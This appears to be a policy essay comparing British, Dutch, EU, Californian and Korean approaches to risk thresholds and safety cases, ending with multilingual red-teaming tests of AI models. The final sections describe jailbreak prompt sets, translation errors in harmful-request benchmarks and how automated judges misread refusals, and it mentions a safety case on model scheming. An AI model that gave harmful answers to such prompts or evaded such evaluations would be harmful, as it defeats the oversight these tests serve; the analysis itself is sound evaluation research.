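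Most cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-100,000 chance of death every year, or one expected death per century. A new containment wall would halve the risk for twenty years, saving a tenth of a life on average. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, valued a life saved at about £1.65 million in 2008, which makes the wall worth about £165,000.

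An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a wall that cost more than its £165,000 benefit. Under the British test, the owner may have to pay several times as much. HSE's guidance mentioned a suggested maximum of ten times the benefit, or £1.65 million here, but left open how the multiple should rise with the danger. The owner and the inspector could reasonably disagree about a wall that cost £800,000, and the owner would have to prove their case to avoid building it.

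HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* also adds numbers to the test. It applies the nuclear regulators' yearly risk limits for the public, one in 10,000 and one in a million, to dangerous work in general, and sets the upper limit for workers at one in 1,000. A risk above the upper limit is generally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Inspectors do not usually ask for further precautions when the risk is below one in a million. Between these levels, people may tolerate the risk if the owner has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

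HSE calls these figures guidelines, warns against using them as "rigid benchmarks", and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, for example, the risk of death for construction workers was about one in 21,000, far below the limit of one in 1,000. The duty to keep reducing risk affects more employers than the limit does, so a country that copied only the numbers would miss the more important part of the British system.

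The lower figure is not decisive either. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from domestic gas in Britain was about one in 1.5 million, below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping simple safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, in danger.

### The Dutch limit

Dutch regulators calculate the yearly chance that an industrial accident would kill a person who never left a given spot. The legal maximum for housing is one in a million. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2021) explain in *Living with Legacy Risk* that nobody may build new homes where the chance is higher, and that existing homes there must be removed.

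The neighbours of the imaginary chemical plant face a risk ten times the Dutch limit. The wall would only halve that risk, so it would not make their homes lawful, however cheap it was. If the plant's owner cut the risk to one in two million, the Dutch limit would require nothing more. A British owner who achieved the same result would still have to take any further reasonably practicable precaution, although an inspector probably wouldn't press for one.

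| Risk | Britain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's yearly chance of death is one in two million | Broadly acceptable, but the duty to take reasonable precautions continues | Within the limit |
| A neighbour's yearly chance of death is one in 100,000 | Tolerable if the owner can show that further precautions would be grossly disproportionate | Too high for housing |
| One accident could kill 50 or more people | Intolerable if likelier than one in 5,000 a year | Over the limit if likelier than one in 2.5 million a year |

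As written, the Dutch standard in the last row is 500 times as strict as the British one for 50 deaths. The Dutch figure comes from a formula that divides one in 1,000 by the square of the number of deaths.

The Dutch government can set different risk limits for different dangers. For floods, the highest permitted yearly risk of death is one in 100,000. When gas extraction in the province of Groningen caused earthquakes, applying the industrial limit, which is ten times stricter, would have meant demolishing and rebuilding homes. In 2017 the government used the flood limit instead. Ale and colleagues attribute the difference between the two limits to available budgets. The Dutch therefore also weigh safety against cost, but the government does it once for a whole class of dangers, whereas in Britain owners and inspectors do it at each site.

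Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared the two countries and concluded that numerically equal criteria "do not necessarily mean the same thing", because each country has its own legal and historical context. The study still found that land use and actual levels of risk were surprisingly similar in both.

British planning practice may explain part of this. HSE advises against most significant housing developments where the yearly risk of death is above ten in a million, does not object on safety grounds where it is below one in a million, and looks more closely at cases in between. A British planner who follows this advice near a chemical plant will often reach the same decision as a Dutch one.

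Legrand's claim that a copied rule becomes a different rule is therefore right about the legal meaning of a one-in-a-million risk threshold, but the difference had little visible effect here. But both countries are rich and have long experience of industrial accidents. The British approach in particular needs inspectors who understand a plant well enough to challenge its owner, and a country without them might get much less safety from the same figures.

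### A challenge from Brussels

An EU directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect of their work. Britain kept the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" from its 1974 Act. According to HSE, the European Commission objected that the directive contains no such qualification, and it took Britain to the European Court of Justice in March 2005.

The court dismissed the case, C-127/05, on 14 June 2007. According to the case summary *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the court held that the directive sets out a general duty without specifying any form of liability. The directive therefore did not require Britain to hold employers liable for accidents that were not their fault, and the Commission had not shown that the British defence broke EU law.

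The title of the HSE's press release, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), slightly overstates the result. The Commission lost because it did not meet its burden of proof. McDonald's *Being reasonable* warned that the dispute might continue because of the opinion of Advocate General Mengozzi, an adviser to the court, even though he supported dismissing the case.

Britain has also read its own formula into stricter European wording. Its regulations on major chemical accidents, which implement another EU directive, require operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent them. Taken literally, this could include very expensive measures with tiny benefits. HSE interpreted the phrase as a duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. British officials thus gave imported words the meaning of a domestic rule, which is close to what Legrand and Teubner would predict. They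 might do the same with an imported duty to reduce the risks of AI.

### One model in three places

The British and Dutch figures measure how likely someone is to die, whereas a compute threshold measures how much calculation went into training a model. AI laws use compute thresholds for the more limited purpose of selecting models for closer attention, and the thresholds don't show whether those models are safe.

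EU law creates a rebuttable presumption that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The developer can present evidence that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk.

California's SB 53 has a simpler test. As Schwab and colleagues note, it defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. South Korea also starts at 10<sup>26</sup> operations but adds two conditions, on state-of-the-art technology and serious harm.

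Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and sells it in all three places. The model's training compute is four times the EU's threshold and 40% of the threshold in each of the other two.

In the EU, the company must notify the Commission. Unless it can rebut the presumption, it must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. In California, the model does not count as a frontier model, so SB 53's duties for frontier models do not apply. In Korea, the model fails the first of three conditions for the safety duties on the most advanced systems, so those duties do not apply either. A Korean hospital or bank that used the model might still come under the separate rules for "high-impact" AI.

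If the company then trains a successor with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the three laws still treat it differently. The EU's presumption applies as before, and the successor is now a frontier model in California. In Korea it has met only the compute test, so the company could still argue that rival models have overtaken it or that it does not threaten broad harm.

| Training compute | European Union | California | South Korea |
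|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Presumed systemic risk, which the developer may contest | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold for advanced systems |
| 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Presumed systemic risk, which the developer may contest | Frontier model | Covered only if it is also state of the art and threatens broad, serious harm |

The EU's figure therefore works more like a British safety number, because it is the starting point for an argument and determines who has to make the case, while California's works more like the Dutch housing limit. This is the reverse of what legal tradition would suggest. Ale and colleagues link the certainty of fixed limits to Roman law, which shaped most of continental Europe, while California has a common-law system like England's. Berkowitz and colleagues also found that a country's legal family was a poor guide to how well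 its borrowed law worked.

A country that copied the EU's threshold would need officials who could judge a developer's rebuttal. Without them, it might accept every rebuttal, which would leave the threshold with no effect, or reject every one, which would make 10<sup>25</sup> a fixed limit. California's threshold needs less expertise to apply, but an unusually dangerous model trained with little compute would fall below it.

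Even a fixed limit needs rules for counting. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its main training run and another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to fine-tune the model. The main run alone is below California's figure, but the total, 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, is above it. A country that borrowed the number without the counting rules would have to decide whether to count fine-tuning, much as Thai bank regulators decided which loans were bad.

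The choice of threshold can also affect research results. Schwab and colleagues used California's threshold, under which neither France nor Canada had a frontier developer. The result might have been different under the EU's lower threshold.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

A law that covers AI models also has to define which harms are serious enough to matter. California sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same figures, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

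The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has no equivalent figure. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that a company following the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market, and could spread at scale through the products built on a model.

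A model that was very good at manipulating voters could pose a systemic risk in Europe without meeting California's definition of catastrophic risk, if it hurt nobody and damaged no property.

The same difference appears in incident reporting. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital network, killing 30 patients and causing $400 million in damage. Both numbers are below California's thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a single death can make an incident serious. California might still require a report on other grounds, for example if the criminals had stolen the model from its developer.

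Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find problems with both approaches. California's figures are clear but leave out moderate harms, such as a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. The EU's wording covers more but is hard to apply. For example, it counts an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as a serious incident. Before a developer could use this as a trigger, someone would have to list those laws, decide what infringes each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in the developer's data.

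They suggest a middle course based on the EU's rules for computer failures at financial companies. Those rules combine several measurable thresholds, including more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours of disruption, and a cost above €100,000. Such thresholds may be harder to apply to AI, because a bank can count the customers locked out of their accounts, while a developer may see a model give dangerous advice and never learn whether anyone followed it.

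More precise numbers would not solve every problem. Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting framework on ten documented incidents. In one, users of the chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images per hour at peak. The incident did not reach the "severe" level in any category of harm, although regulators treated it as severe. The scale had no good way to measure distress or loss of dignity. Ten cases are a small sample, and other assessors might have scored them differently.

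Both kinds of definition would mean something different if another country copied them. The EU's refers to EU law and the EU market, so a recipient would have to substitute its own. Kenya, for example, has a different list of protected rights, and a risk could be significant for its market but negligible for Europe's. California's figures could be copied unchanged, but $1 billion in damage would be a much greater disaster for a small, poor country than for California.

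HSE's guidance shows how much a copied number can leave out. Its criterion for industrial accidents also uses 50 deaths, but treats the risk of such an accident as intolerable only if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. HSE derived the criterion from the risk at industrial sites on Canvey Island. Ministers judged that risk just tolerable after Parliament had discussed the danger and the sites had made improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid for very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium, and would presumably be even more cautious about applying it to AI.

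California's threshold of 50 sets only the size of the harm, not how likely that harm must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. A developer and a regulator could therefore accept the definition and still disagree about whether to release a model.

### From company policy to law

Many leading developers have policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise to strengthen safeguards or halt. A government could write these thresholds into law instead of inventing its own. But a company can decide what a vague threshold in its own policy meant, while a court or regulator would need something more definite.

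Developers' published safety policies often don't specify how much risk is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for describing in words the outcomes it wanted to prevent, but only 22% overall for setting a risk tolerance. One of those outcomes was widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The paper says the policy should state how probable and how severe a harm would have to be to exceed the tolerance. Without that, a court would have to decide whether losses of $500 each for 10,000 victims counted as "widespread" damage.

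Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the outside reviewers of its safety case looked at New York's law and a British government risk scale and settled on more than $1 billion in economic damage, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. An accident that killed 75 people would be catastrophic under New York's definition, but it would count as severe under the reviewers' definition only if it also caused more than $1 billion in economic damage or thousands of injuries. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company's claim covered only the model or included the tools and software around it.

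The tests that support a threshold require similar choices. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), researchers sorted 19 public benchmarks under the four risks in the EU's code. The legal categories were broad and each benchmark measured something specific, so the researchers linked the benchmarks to particular harms and the harms to the risks. They kept the benchmarks they judged to give the clearest evidence. Another team could make different choices and reach a different conclusion about the same model.

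British safety law suggests another obstacle. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its staff not to enforce a high standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. Until HSE has evaluated the standard and recognised it as good practice, an employer that adopted it may return to a lower one that the law accepts. If a British AI regulator followed the same approach, a threshold that two or three leading developers had adopted voluntarily would not bind them or other developers.

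A legislature could instead require each company to publish its own policy and keep to it, as California does. The thresholds would keep their wording, and the company would still control what they mean. Companies may also write vaguer policies once breaking them can lead to a penalty. That would make the law a legal irritant in Teubner's sense, because it would change the documents it relied on.

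The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the threshold. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that gives novices "significant" help in making a pathogen. In a trial, novices with the model complete nine of twenty planning steps on average, while those without it complete seven, and the trial is too small to rule out chance. The company can't release the model on this evidence if it has to prove that the model is below the threshold, as the mine owner in *Edwards* had to prove the defence, but it can if the regulator has to prove that the model is above it.

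## Does a safety case work without the regulator it was designed for?

The mine owner in *Edwards* had to justify its precautions only after a man had died. With a safety case, a company must do this before it may start a reactor or an oil platform. This protects people only if someone competent reads the company's argument and can reject it.

### From reactors to oil platforms

After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Britain passed its first Nuclear Installations Act and set up an inspectorate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases in the nuclear industry to 1965. Today every operator of a British nuclear site needs a licence. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

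Some of the paperwork exists because inspectors had already used their power. In the early 1970s they stopped the construction of reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national electricity company a great deal. The company did not want to face such demands late in construction again, which led to a new preliminary safety report, prepared before building began.

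The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, some of which led to successful prosecutions of the operator, Occidental. But Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the inspectors had missed obvious deficiencies. In remarks quoted by the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), he questioned whether this type of inspection could ever show how well a company managed safety.

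Cullen recommended that operators submit a safety case for every installation to a single specialist regulator, which would have to accept it before a new installation could start work. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. In Parliament, an opposition spokesman said the old inspectorate had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations in 1988, and the energy minister replied that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60 (Hansard, 1990). They were probably counting different staff at different dates.

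### Why operators took it seriously

The 1992 regulations required the operator to show that its safety management was adequate and that it had reduced the risks of a major accident as far as was reasonably practicable. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, saw preparing the case as a main benefit because it made operators understand their own installations. Barrell ran the new regulator, a division of HSE.

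Chemical plants on land only had to give HSE certain information about their hazards. HSE had to accept or refuse each offshore safety case, and from the end of November 1995 it was illegal to operate offshore without an accepted one. Barrell reasoned that it would be inconsistent to require operators to demonstrate safety and then not decide whether they had done so.

The government also funded staff who could make that decision. It planned to raise the annual budget for offshore safety from £13 million to £35 million within four years. The division started with about 100 staff in April 1991, had 226 a year later, and aimed for about 400 by 1994.

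HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) gives examples of what these people achieved. By March 1995 they had raised 13 problems that an operator had to resolve before acceptance and 575 that might prevent it. One company replaced mooring lines, and another agreed to protect the route to its lifeboats from heat. The owner of one drilling rig had neither shown that the risks to its crew were tolerable nor committed to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

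In a limited sample, about 10% of objections led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest produced only clarification or extra information. HSE suggested that companies did better work because they knew specialists would examine it, and that this indirect effect might matter at least as much as the direct improvements. That is plausible, but HSE could not measure it.

Involving workers was harder. Operators had to consult safety representatives, and Parliament made it unfair dismissal to fire a representative for doing the job. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% said the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. But more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, and 19% of safety representatives seemed unaware that managers had to consult them.

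HSE also compared risk estimates for thirteen installations before and after planned improvements. Total expected deaths fell about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, mostly on three old platforms. These estimates came from the companies' own safety cases and assumed that the companies would finish the work. HSE warned that other laws, new technology and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed too. By the end of 1995 the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

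Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered* gives a much less favourable account, in which oil companies effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations in negotiations with the regulator. So even a well-funded regulator with the power to refuse may have been weaker in practice than it looked.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in an area with no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft had a safety case that took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

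Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the 2009 review, used a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), to explain what had gone wrong. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody at the base where the Nimrods were stationed helped prepare it, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the identified risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly controlled.

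The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The ministry hired an independent adviser, but nobody outside the ministry and its contractors had to accept the safety case before the aircraft could fly.

Experienced engineers wrote the Nimrod's safety case in Britain, where the method began, so foreign law or culture can't explain its failure. Haddon-Cave also found similar faults described in evidence to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". If a safety case fails in a country that borrowed the method, investigators should check for faults like these before they blame the borrowing.

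Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with a major role for front-line crews, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry later rejected risk cases.

### Oil companies, Australia and the EU

Oil companies were among the first to take the British method abroad. In the survey for HSE's evaluation, 15 of 16 operating companies said the regulations had benefited their operations overseas, and three large ones said they used safety cases worldwide. Some adopted the whole system and others only its main elements, with less detail. Sometimes no local law required this, so no local inspector had to accept the result, and the only evidence that it helped is what the managers said.

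According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), Australian law largely moved from detailed rules for offshore oil to a performance-based system after Piper Alpha, and now requires a safety case for every offshore petroleum facility.

Australia also gained people who had run the British system. Peter Wilkinson worked in HSE's offshore division from 1991 to 2001, helped develop its safety case regime, and then became the main architect of Australia's national offshore safety regulator. He brought experience of challenging safety cases that Australia couldn't have got from the text of the regulations. Australia still had a serious blowout at the Montara oilfield in 2009, but one accident can't show whether the system reduced the risk.

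The European Union followed with its offshore safety directive, 2013/30/EU, which *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) presents as a response to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The directive requires operators to submit a "report on major hazards", which resembles a safety case, and a national authority must accept it before they start work. The EU can order a country to appoint such an authority but cannot supply experienced inspectors, who may be hard to find or keep in a country with only a few platforms.

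### Sixty inspectors for 3,500 installations

Many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer who advised the presidential commission on the spill, opposed the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She later summarised her argument in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers.

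Her most concrete objection was about staffing. Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as installations, and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations. Two American agencies shared about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or roughly 58 installations per inspector. An inspector who spent one week on each safety case would need more than a year to read their share once, with no time left to visit platforms. The comparison is rough because installations vary greatly in size, but size can't explain the whole gap.

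The United States instead required offshore companies to run and audit safety management systems, without requiring a regulator to accept a safety case for each installation. This choice roughly fits Kahn-Freund's argument about power, but a shortage of inspectors could explain it just as well as the political resistance he had in mind.

California considered the same question after an August 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Staff at the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate, proposed safety cases for the state's refineries. The board's members disagreed about this, and in 2017 California strengthened its existing refinery rules instead.

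The board's chair had argued in the *New York Times* that Europe had only a third as many chemical accidents as the United States. Leveson replied that differences in industry, technology and politics make such comparisons unreliable. She noted that the United States did better than France on another measure, fatal accidents at work.

### Would detailed rules work better?

Leveson also thinks the method itself is flawed. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and reviewers can share this bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also reports her criticism of safety cases that try to provide assurance after the event. She prefers detailed regulation based on past experience, which specifies what a company must do and leaves it less room to choose a convenient argument.

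She also doubts that any regulator could judge every kind of argument a company might submit. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the companies' risk calculations. She asked how they could know whether the calculations were even reasonable, and he had no answer.

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson replies that British and Australian regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously in order to counter confirmation bias. He also says that published North Sea data do not support Leveson's unsourced claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases. His argument that the regulator matters is convincing, but he helped design the British and Australian systems and had a professional interest in defending them.

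The data can't settle the dispute. Wilkinson's North Sea figures begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations, so we can't use them to compare safety before and after. Major accidents are also rare, and common injuries are a poor measure of the risk of one, because a platform where few workers slip on the stairs may still have a badly maintained gas pipe. Leveson points out that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. Wilkinson answers that detailed rules suit a small number of similar submarines run by one organisation better than oil installations that differ in design and ownership.

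Detailed rules also depend on a safety argument, although companies don't have to write it. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, the computer scientist John Rushby suggests that a committee drafting a technical standard in effect constructs a general safety case without recording it. Leveson argued in a second message to the list that a company following a required process cannot select only favourable evidence. This limits the company's bias, but not any bias in the committee that chose the process.

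Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) recommend that safety case writers search for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might be wrong, and record how they resolved them. But *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that this bias may be impossible to remove. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases.

Leveson and Wilkinson disagree less than they seem to about whether a country should borrow safety cases. Leveson thinks they would fail in America partly because it has too few qualified inspectors, and Wilkinson thinks they work in countries that have enough. Leveson's alternative, detailed rules based on past accidents, is weaker for AI because the most capable models don't have the history such rules need.

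### What an AI safety case contains

When Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed the method for the most capable AI models, they wrote that there was little clarity about what such a document would look like. They described four parts, illustrated with an invented model:

- The scope covers the model and the conditions of its use. In the example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant reports suspected misuse to staff.
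- The objective defines "safe enough". Here, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million.
- The argument explains why the model meets the objective. This one is an "inability argument", which holds that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried.
- The evidence includes test results, reports from outside red-teamers, and expert opinions on which abilities would be dangerous.

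The example also allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model. If they improve by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case.

A safety case has to rely mostly on argument, because no test can directly measure a risk of one in ten million. If a model fails to give dangerous help in all of 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be about three in 1,000. The developer has to explain why such results support a much stronger claim, and the reader has to be able to find any weak step in that explanation. Buhl and colleagues offered their example as an illustration and did not claim that it would be good enough for a real model.

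Safety cases for AI have since attracted much more interest. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies, and that the British AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024 and has published templates. But Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the practice.

In aviation, nuclear power and other established fields, engineers start the safety case early and use it to change the design. AI researchers have mostly written theirs to justify releasing a finished model. Feakins and colleagues compare this to declaring an aircraft safe because it did not crash in tests, although its safety should also come from decisions made throughout its design. They warn that the result could be "paper safety", the fault that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod safety case.

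They also criticise a published template for giving evidence but no argument for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. If the model fails all 50 hacking tasks in a test, someone still has to explain why a criminal using it with better tools and more time would fail too.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the traditional practice needs changing as well. An aircraft's designers specify what it should do, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. A model can also change without its user's consent. If a hospital writes a safety case for a chatbot in March and the supplier updates the underlying model in May, the case describes a product that the hospital no longer uses.

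Lee and colleagues propose standard templates and software that updates the safety case as new test results arrive. This is compatible with Feakins and colleagues' main criticism, since a model that keeps changing needs a safety case that its developer maintains throughout the model's life. But software can only show that a safety case is current and complete, so someone still has to judge whether the argument is good.

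### Who can say no to an AI developer?

Buhl and colleagues expected the developer to write the safety case, an independent party to review it, and a board of directors or regulator to decide. At present the developer is usually the first to read its own case. Outsiders, such as those who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, may find serious gaps but cannot stop a release, and neither can Britain's AI Security Institute. A British developer therefore decides whether its own argument is convincing, much as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod.

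The closest equivalent in EU law is the "model report". Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office a report by the time they put a model covered by the code's safety chapter on the market. It describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and includes available reports from outside evaluators. The company must also justify accepting the remaining risks and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report is a safety case in most respects because it contains an argument as well as test results.

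The main difference is that the AI Office does not have to accept the report before the company releases the model. In some circumstances the company can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office has substantial powers to enforce the rules afterwards. It can demand information, test a model, or require a company to restrict or withdraw it. But officials must find the problem after people have started using the model, while HSE could keep an oil platform closed until its operator had answered every serious objection.

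| Setting | Who has to make the case | Who examines it | Who can refuse it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore oil | The operator, by law | HSE's specialists | HSE |
| The Nimrod | The ministry, with its contractors | The ministry and a hired adviser | Nobody outside the ministry |
| American offshore oil | No safety case required | Auditors check the management system | Nobody, on the basis of a safety case |
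| AI in Britain | The developer, voluntarily | The developer and reviewers it invites | Only the developer |
| AI in the EU | The developer, through a model report if it signs the code | The AI Office | Only the developer, though the AI Office can act later |

The workforce is harder to replace than it appears in the table. Oil workers know how their platform operates in practice, and they may die if its safety case is wrong. An AI company's engineers know the model well but are usually in no more danger from it than anyone else. The people who see its failures in daily use, such as nurses or teachers, mostly work for other organisations and may never hear of the safety case. A developer could ask them what goes wrong before writing the safety case, which would cost little and require no new law.

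A country without an AI developer faces a further problem, because the safety cases it receives will describe use elsewhere. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer's staff investigate suspected misuse. If a foreign hospital ran the same model on its own servers, those staff might never see a report, and that part of the argument would fail even though the model had not changed.

In the 1980s Britain planned to build an American-designed reactor at Sizewell, although its rules had developed around gas-cooled reactors. British inspectors did their own review of the design, which led them to publish the principles they would use to judge safety cases for new reactors. They could do this because Britain had by then employed nuclear inspectors for more than twenty years.

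## Do red-teaming tests measure the same thing in another country?

A country without experienced AI inspectors can still borrow a red-teaming test. Its officials translate a list of harmful requests, send them to the model and count the bad answers. Government institutes have tried this in ten languages, and their results suggest that the count can change for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the model is.

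### Equal scores, unequal risk

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Comparing scores across two languages also requires measurement invariance, which means that equal scores reflect equal amounts of that property. A test can be valid in English but lack measurement invariance after translation.

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests in English and the same 1,000 in Swahili. The chatbot gives 50 harmful answers in each language. It understands every English request but misunderstands 300 of the Swahili ones and replies to those with harmless nonsense.

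| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Requests understood | 1,000 | 700 |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 50 |
| Safety score | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful answers as a share of requests understood | 5% | 7.1% |

The scores are equal, but a Swahili speaker whose request the model understands is more likely to receive a harmful answer. If the next version understands all 1,000 Swahili requests and refuses the same proportion of those it understands, it will give about 71 harmful answers, and its Swahili score will fall to 93% although nobody has weakened its safeguards.

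*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests in languages a model handles badly often confuse unsafe answers with basic grammatical failure. *TukaBench* (2026), a test for African languages, deals with this by sorting answers into "jailbroken", "refused" and "deflected". The 300 nonsense replies would count as deflected, so they would no longer raise the safety score.

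### Two models in ten languages

The institutes' international network ran its multilingual test in the months before February 2025. Singapore led the work, and every member except the United States took part. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results.

The testers chose two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. They started with 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards). The institutes produced more than 6,000 new translations in nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Swahili.

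A third model marked whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People fluent in each language then checked these marks, and the published scores use the human verdicts.

On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in other languages were usually a little below the English ones, and none was more than about 10 to 15% lower. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

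The judge and the human checkers disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of assessments, compared with 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. These numbers are rough, because the published results come from one run per language and some languages had only one human checker.

The testers' notes on individual prompts are more useful than the averages. A score could mislead because the translation had changed the question, the judge had misread the answer, or the request was lawful in the country concerned.

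### When translation changes the question

One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used *menyalin*, "copy", which sounds much more innocent. A model that helps someone copy handwriting has not necessarily failed the test the writer of the English prompt intended.

Small translation errors mattered too. In another prompt, the Malay translation changed the English word "Hello" to "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word. Some Telugu prompts had been translated twice, from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so they carried over any mistake from the first translation.

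Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found worse errors in MultiJail, an existing set of harmful prompts in ten languages. "Hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", and "roofie a drink" had become "steal a drink". Native speakers checked 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Such errors can raise or lower a score, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that translated benchmarks can make a model look more or less capable than it is.

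Better translators would solve only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues calculated that translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier a prompt became in another language. They also asked native speakers to review 30 prompts whose difficulty had changed a great deal despite a perfect translation. In 12 of these, the speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or to American social security numbers, which few people in Thailand, for example, have.

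### When the judge misreads the answer

English refusals in the joint test often began with words like "I cannot". Farsi refusals tended to begin with an explanation, and some offered a lawful alternative without saying no. The Canadian team that checked them suggests that a blunt refusal may seem impolite to Farsi speakers. The automated judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the answer.

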